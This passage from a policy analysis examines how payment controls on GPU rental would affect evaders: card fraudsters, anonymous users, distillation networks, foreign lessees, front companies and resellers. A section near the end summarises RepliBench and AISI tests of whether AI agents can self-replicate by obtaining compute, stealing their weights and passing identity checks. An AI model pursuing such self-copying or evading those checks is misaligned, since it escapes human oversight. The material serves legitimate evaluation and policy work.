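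A spending threshold can have a similar effect. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 customers spend more than the threshold, and that half of the evaders are among them. If the providers apply the original check only to these 2,000, it flags 30 evaders and 39 lawful customers, so 43 per cent of the flags are correct. The other 50 evaders never face the check. Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 50 can do with the smaller amounts they rent.

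### What checks cost providers

The main evidence on providers' costs comes from the dispute over the cloud rule proposed in 2024, though the figures apply only loosely to payment limits on GPU rental. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them a total of about $0.27 million to $171.7 million a year, or roughly $93,000 per firm at the high end. It assumed that each customer check would take an employee 20 minutes.

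The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies and other internet businesses, called these estimates unrealistic. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up an identification programme. The Coalition explained that most sign-up systems collect only billing information, so the company would have to connect its system to an identity-verification firm and store sensitive documents securely for years. It would also have to check its American customers to be sure which customers were foreign.

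A GPU host with 200 H100s, all rented year-round at $3.92 an hour each, would take in about $6.9 million a year. A $1 million bill would use up almost 15 per cent of that, whereas one of the largest clouds could easily afford it.

The Coalition represents companies that would have to pay, and its $1 million figure comes from a single unnamed member. It also cites a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, compared with Commerce's estimate of $39. Banks' reviews often involve complicated companies and involve legal duties that a GPU host does not have, so they are a poor guide to the cost of checking a four-person start-up. But 20 minutes seems optimistic for a foreign company with several layers of owners. A spending threshold would narrow the disagreement over total cost, because hosts would have to check far fewer customers thoroughly.

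Commerce considered but rejected an exemption for small providers, because attackers could use even a small unregulated provider to harm the wider network. That reasoning is weaker for large training runs, which a host with 64 GPUs cannot support by itself. An exemption would still help a customer who split an order among many small hosts. Commerce did let providers apply for an exemption if they ran an approved programme to deter abuse.

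Neither side could show how much the checks would improve security. Commerce wrote that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits. The Coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and could expand the market for stolen identities. The committee was considering cyberattacks, so its conclusion does not settle whether checks on large GPU customers would work.

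### Customers who would struggle to comply

Accepting only identity-linked payments costs the host less than running its own identity checks, but it excludes people without a suitable account. The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that 79 per cent of adults had an account with a bank, similar institution or mobile-money provider in 2024, which leaves about 1.3 billion without one. In the United States, the FDIC's 2023 survey found that 4.2 per cent of households had no bank account. Account ownership is probably higher than average among people who want to rent data-centre GPUs, so in that respect these figures overstate the problem.

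They also understate it, because many people with an account have no card that a foreign merchant will accept. The customer in Cameroon whose prepaid card Azure rejected had money to spend but could not easily get a credit card. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* says customers can add credit from PayPal but must also keep a valid credit card on file. Students who have only a debit card face a similar obstacle. There appears to be no survey of how many GPU customers such rules turn away.

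People who have reason to fear exposure may avoid renting GPUs even if they could pass an identity check. The Coalition argues that identity rules would most harm users under repressive governments who rely on VPNs, forums and file storage. This argument applies more strongly to the broad 2024 proposal than to a threshold for GPU rental, because few dissidents need eight H100s for a week. Someone might still want a GPU for an afternoon to transcribe sensitive interviews without sending them to an AI company. Linking a wallet to a name also raises the financial-privacy objection.

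The Coalition also expects some lawful customers to give false details or move to foreign providers, particularly companies that regard their ownership as confidential. Egan and Heim also warn that customers who value privacy highly could move to places with lighter rules if the United States acted alone. Neither measures how many would leave.

### Lighter ways to comply

An exemption for small amounts would help most of these people, since it would cover the afternoon of transcription and most coursework. A low exemption is also harder to exploit than a high one. Running Alder's 64 H100s for 30 days would take 181 accounts that each spent less than $1,000, compared with four that each spent less than $50,000. Managing 181 accounts takes effort and gives providers many more chances to notice a shared device or card.

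Students who need more could have their university vouch for them. Academic login systems already let a university confirm to an outside website that someone is a current member without sharing their name. A GPU provider could accept that confirmation along with a fixed code for each student, and set a spending limit. If an investigator later asked, the university could identify the student. No published proposal for GPU rental appears to include this arrangement, and universities might refuse to take responsibility for what students do with the machines. The arrangement would also not help independent researchers, or students whose universities the provider does not recognise.

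For everyone else, the provider could check identity directly and then accept a prepaid card or stablecoin. A verification firm could examine the customer's documents and tell the provider only that the customer had passed, which would keep passport copies off a small host's systems. Commerce estimates that a check costs $39. Charged once, that would add about 5 per cent to the $753 price of renting a server for a day, but about 80 per cent to the $48 a student would pay for 100 hours on a gaming card.

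## Which evaders payment controls catch

A payment control can affect an evader in three ways. It can block a purchase, as when a compute provider refuses an unverified card. It can link accounts that share a card or wallet. It can also leave evidence, such as a name on a bank transfer that an investigator reads a year later. A control often has one of these effects without the others. For example, a bank transfer from a front company goes through, but it leaves a record that ties the company to a bank account and to whoever opened it.

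Nobody appears to have counted the people and companies that evade limits on GPU rental, or recorded how they pay. The evidence comes from a few investigations and prosecutions, and much of it concerns accessing AI models or buying servers rather than renting GPUs.

### Stolen cards, free trials and hijacked accounts

Some customers never intend to pay. The best-documented group of them ran PurpleUrchin, a campaign that used free and limited-time cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, a January 2023 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the group's activity to August 2019. Unit 42 found that the group had created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at the cloud platform Heroku. At the campaign's peak in November 2022, the group's software opened three to five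 accounts a minute at the code-hosting site GitHub.

The account figures are well supported because Unit 42 collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own software and data. The evidence on payment is weaker, because the researchers inferred from unpaid bills on some accounts that the group had signed up with stolen or fake cards. One of the largest bills they found was $190, though they suspected that others were much larger. At the $3.92 per GPU-hour used earlier, $190 would rent eight H100s for about six hours. PurpleUrchin shows how cheaply a fraudster can open accounts, but it did not involve GPU rental.

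Accepting only identity-linked cards would not by itself keep such a group out, because a stolen card is linked to the identity of its real holder. 3-D Secure works better because the issuer asks the real cardholder to authenticate the payment. A deposit protects the provider from an unpaid bill, but a fraudster can also pay the deposit with a stolen card, and the provider then learns of the fraud weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge.

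US prosecutors brought a larger case against Charles O. Parks III, a Nebraska man who obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers in 2021 and did not pay for it. According to the Justice Department, he opened accounts under several names and through companies he controlled, and persuaded the providers to give him more capacity and let him pay later. He used the machines, many of them with GPUs, to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024 and was sentenced in 2025 to a year and a day in prison. Restricting anonymous and cryptocurrency payment would probably have made little difference, since Parks had real companies to sign up with. The providers' mistake was to extend credit, and requiring payment in advance would have limited their losses.

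Card fraud has since become part of the trade in access to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen credit cards and stolen API keys (the codes that programs use to log in). *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also lists stolen cards as one way middlemen obtain accounts, along with free credits and discounts for students and companies. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Fraudsters could also exploit a scheme in which universities vouch for students who want to rent GPUs.

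Rules about payment methods would not stop a thief who takes over somebody else's account. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone who stole a cloud customer's login could similarly rent GPUs and charge them to the victim's genuine card. A cap on hourly spending would limit the damage, and an unexpected bill may alert the victim.

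Providers already have strong reasons to stop most of these people, because the providers bear the losses. A government rule would therefore add less here than it would for customers who pay in full and harm someone else.

### People who want to stay anonymous

Some individuals and small groups may be willing to pay for a GPU but not to give their names. They include people with innocent reasons for privacy, hackers who need a server for a few days, and people who want to adapt a model for something harmful. They might pay with a prepaid card, a crypto-funded card from a brand that does not check its customers' identities, or stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet.

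The delay a control adds depends on how many of these routes it closes. If a provider refuses direct cryptocurrency payments but accepts any card, the delay may be negligible, since The Economist's reporter obtained a crypto-funded card within minutes. If the provider also refuses unverified cards, the customer has to borrow a verified person's card, find a reseller or look for a less careful host, which would probably take hours or days. The extra cost is also likely to be modest. If a reseller added 10 per cent to the $5,268 price of a week on eight H100s, the customer would pay another $527. The delay and cost might deter a curious amateur, but probably not somebody with a definite plan.

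Payment controls are a heavier burden for people who need a steady supply of accounts, such as hackers who abandon each server after an attack. Each new account requires another card or accomplice and gives them another chance to make a mistake that links it to the last one. PurpleUrchin's operators largely avoided this burden by using accounts that offered something free.

Nobody has tested these estimates on GPU customers. The closest measurements come from DDoS-for-hire services, where the loss of PayPal apparently drove away many casual customers before the trade settled on cryptocurrency. For a more recent comparison, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes people in China who reach Western AI tools with virtual private networks, foreign phone numbers and international payment methods. Claude users who take these precautions still often report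 that Anthropic suspended them without warning. Their posts do not show how Anthropic detected them, but they suggest that a provider can use other signals to catch people whose payments cleared.

Many of these customers would also stay below any practical spending threshold, so payment controls are poorly suited to catching this group unless the harm requires at least a few dozen GPUs for several weeks.

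### One organisation behind thousands of accounts

Payment data can be more useful for linking accounts to each other than for refusing them. The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation.

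In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic listed shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing as signs that the accounts were working together. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each message. The payments did not reveal who was behind the accounts. Anthropic does not mention payments in explaining how it identified Moonshot and MiniMax.

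When accounts share a payment card, a provider that catches one can use the card to find the others. Suppose a network pays for 5,000 accounts with 50 cards, each covering 100 accounts. A provider that catches one account then has a reason to examine the other 99 on the same card. If the network buys a separate virtual card for every account, catching one doesn't help a provider find the others if it can compare only card numbers. The card issuer might still see that one person funded all the cards if it looked, but it would not know which of the merchants' customers were causing trouble.

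Alibaba's alleged campaign resembles this second arrangement. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company used two main pools of fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026 and exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude. The operators hid the origin of the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool by using virtual-card payments, disposable email addresses and connections routed through other people's homes. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so two correctly linked accounts may share a supplier but not a customer.

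Alibaba did not respond to The Economist's request for comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic had earlier made an accusation to US senators and White House officials involving nearly 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. The two sets of figures come from separate allegations and cannot be combined into one total.

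Anthropic is well placed to count accounts on its own system, but it competes with the companies it accuses and supports stricter export controls. It has not published the payment records, and no outside body appears to have checked its attributions. It also has not said how often honest customers share a card, which any provider would need to know before treating sharing as suspicious. A university department or a small firm may well pay for dozens of accounts with one card.

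The method should also work for GPU rental, probably on a smaller scale. An account for an AI model can be useful with very little traffic, but someone who wants GPUs usually has to rent at least one whole chip, and often a whole server, through each account. A GPU host is therefore more likely to face ten or a hundred linked accounts than 5,000. Anthropic's response to suspicious links is also worth copying. When it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. A GPU host that found the same card on 20 accounts could likewise ask for a KYC check, which the university department would pass.

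### Companies that lease chips abroad

The largest known cases involve companies that had no need to hide how they paid. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware. That is nearly seven times the 334 B200s needed to pass the threshold of the 2026 remote-access rule.

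Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. PC Gamer reports that a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. Aivres sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat bought them only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer, according to Fudzilla. Lawyers said the arrangement, which predated the 2026 rule, was legal.

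Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, used the same opening. According to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*, which relays a CNBC report, the White House announced in July 2026 that Moonshot had accessed Blackwell chips through a site in Thailand. This access also predated the 2026 rule, so the rental itself was probably lawful. That doesn't settle whether every chip reached Thailand under the right licence.

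None of these reports names a bank or describes how the renter paid, but it is reasonable to infer that the money moved through ordinary corporate accounts. A telecoms company that spends $100 million on equipment for one customer will want a signed contract and a payer it can sue, and nothing in the reports suggests payment by card or cryptocurrency. The Brisbane cluster, whose customer paid in cryptocurrency through a smart contract, looks like the exception among the large cases.

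Moonshot later agreed to rent B300 chips in Indonesia from a South-East Asian neocloud for $150 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which cites The Information. It would have paid about 50 per cent ($75 million) in advance, compared with around 15 per cent ($22.5 million) in a typical contract. If the contract ran for three years, $150 million would rent about 1,100 B300s at the $5.02 reserved price cited earlier, about five times the number that passes the threshold.

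The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* describes another set of contracts, which Bloomberg found in documents filed with regulators in Beijing. In August 2026, Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, each valued in the contracts at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350 per cent above the going rate in the United States. The comparison is loose because the value in a rental contract may not be a sale price. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold 256 B300s, just over the 223 needed to reach the threshold.

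Unusual prepayment and a price far above the market both resemble the red flags in US export guidance. But a host that noticed them would have learned only that its customer urgently wanted chips. The host already knew the customer was Moonshot, so a same-name payment rule would only have confirmed its identity, and the rental would have gone ahead.

A rule about who the customer was apparently ended the Indonesian deal. The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported on 19 November that Moonshot had withdrawn after the US government restricted remote access. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, and Moonshot could return if the neocloud obtained a licence. Still, because of the timing, this is the best available sign that an ownership rule can stop a rental that a payment rule would have allowed.

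The allegations about Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, are more serious and less settled. Trade records show that it has bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia since 2023, according to CNN's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. The US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed in a joint statement on 16 November that they were investigating whether chips had been diverted, but they disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

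Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and CNN reports that it has hired an American law firm to verify its compliance. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that an internal Nvidia review in December 2025 found no evidence of diversion, although the US says Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent hardware out of the country, and that the Malaysian prime minister has said there is no evidence it did.

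If Megaspeed rented out chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, that was generally lawful before November 2026, whereas moving restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal. Controls on how customers pay for GPU rental would not prevent such smuggling, because smuggled chips are not rented from the company that reported buying them.

The financial links in the case are still visible. UA.News relays a Financial Times report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remains its largest customer. CNN found corporate filings, including pledges of collateral, that connect Megaspeed subsidiaries to Alibaba. A loan secured on registered collateral is among the least anonymous forms of commercial finance. This visibility didn't stop the business from growing, but it gave reporters and investigators records to trace.

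A prosecution in Singapore shows how such records can become evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that prosecutors have charged an executive and two companies over the purchase of 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware. The companies allegedly bought the servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and the executive faces 41 charges. The case concerns hardware sales rather than rental, the allegations have not been tested in court, and Tom's Hardware does not say how the companies paid. Still, prosecutors who can list every transaction are in a much stronger position than investigators who have only a wallet address.

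When a company rents GPUs under its own name, payment controls leave a record but don't block the rental. That record became more useful when the 2026 rule took effect, because a host that received transfers from an account in Moonshot's name could hardly claim not to know its customer. Investigators would still need to obtain the records, which may be held by a bank in Jakarta that has no obligation to give them to the US government.

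### Front companies and resellers

A front company puts another legal entity between the evader and the compute provider. Anthropic says that MiniMax built a proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious link to it and does not disclose the relationship. The service sells access only to Anthropic and OpenAI models, not to Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax probably set it up to harvest users' exchanges with American models. The allegation concerns access to models, but a shell company could just as easily open an account with a GPU host.

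A front company can have a genuine registration, a bank account in its own name and a director who answers the telephone, so it passes a check that the customer and the account holder have the same name. Payment controls still force an evader to register the company and open the account, which takes time and money and creates records of directors, addresses and bank signatories. They also tie the company to one bank, whose staff may ask where its income comes from. An evader who wants several fronts has to repeat the process for each one. The time and money required are trivial for a large company but may be prohibitive for an individual.

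Resellers differ from front companies because they often have a real business and many customers. A reseller may buy computing power lawfully, pay on time and never ask what its customers do with it. Chinese users of AI models commonly pay a "transfer station", which buys access in a permitted country and resells it. Anthropic describes one account that relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One customer was drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic connected the account to a banned network through the internet addresses its operator used, not through a payment.

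Some resellers appear to buy in bulk. The Economist reports that a crypto-card provider in Hong Kong, which serves Chinese-speaking users, has taken in more than $355 million in dollar stablecoins since late 2024 and processed 4,000 transactions. If the two figures describe the same payments, the average payment is almost $89,000, far more than one person spends on a subscription. Some observers suspect, but have not shown, that many of the transfers pay for wholesale access to AI models. Nobody has reported a comparable flow of money to GPU hosts.

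Restricting unverified cards could hinder resellers of this type, but it would not stop a reseller with a company bank account. For that kind of reseller, a more useful control is to require it to identify its own customers, as the 2024 proposal would. Without those records, an investigator can trace a payment to the reseller but not to the customer.

The final user can be far removed from the account holder. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought recorded exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. If so, SenseTime did not need an account to get these exchanges. A company short of GPUs could similarly pay someone else to train a model for it, as in the earlier example of a German firm with a Chinese client.

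### AI agents without a legal identity

An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out a series of actions by itself. It cannot hold a passport or open a bank account in its own name, so to rent GPUs it must either use an account that a person has provided or find a way to rent without one. With x402, a funded wallet could be enough to rent them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the necessary skills. *RepliBench* (Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides what a model must do to copy itself across the internet into four parts: obtaining resources, stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copying them to new machines, and staying in operation there. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families and reports results for five models.

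RepliBench, which tested the skills AI models would need to copy themselves, found that models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. The paper concluded that the models did not then pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but were improving quickly.

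The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes further tests on simplified versions of such tasks, including passing the KYC checks needed to use financial services. Success rates in its self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. According to the report, a model in the real world would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing, which the models the institute tested seemed unable to do. The tests covered models from 2025 and earlier, and considerably stronger ones have appeared since.

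The most directly relevant control requires each wallet to be registered to a verified owner before it can be used to pay. It would block an agent that had money but nobody to vouch for it, as long as the identity check could detect forged documents and generated faces.

### Evaders and controls compared

The likely effects in this table are judgements about GPU rental. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring markets.

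| Evader | Most relevant control | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen-card and free-trial fraudsters | 3-D Secure, payment in advance, limits on new accounts | Blocks many purchases, and providers already have reason to use it | Good on numbers of accounts, inferred on cards (Unit 42); one US conviction |
| Users of hijacked accounts | Spending caps | Limits the loss but does not block access | One case involving AI models (Anthropic) |
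| Individuals and small groups seeking anonymity | Refusing unverified cards and unregistered wallets | Adds hours or days above a threshold, and little or nothing below it | Inferred from DDoS-for-hire services and crypto-funded cards |
| One organisation behind many accounts | Comparing cards and wallets across accounts | Links accounts until the evader uses a separate card for each | Company's own account, with no outside check (Anthropic) |
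| Companies renting abroad in their own or a subsidiary's name | Same-name payment rule | Leaves evidence but does not block | Press reports on INF Tech and Moonshot, with the payment method inferred |
| Front companies | Same-name payment rule, ownership checks | The payment leaves evidence; only an ownership check might block | Allegation about MiniMax and access to AI models (Anthropic) |
| Resellers with lawful accounts | Duty to identify their own customers | The payment leads only to the reseller | Cases involving AI models; inferred for GPUs |
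| AI agents without a verified owner | Registering the wallet's owner | Blocks the purchase if the identity check is sound | Controlled tests of models from 2025 and earlier |
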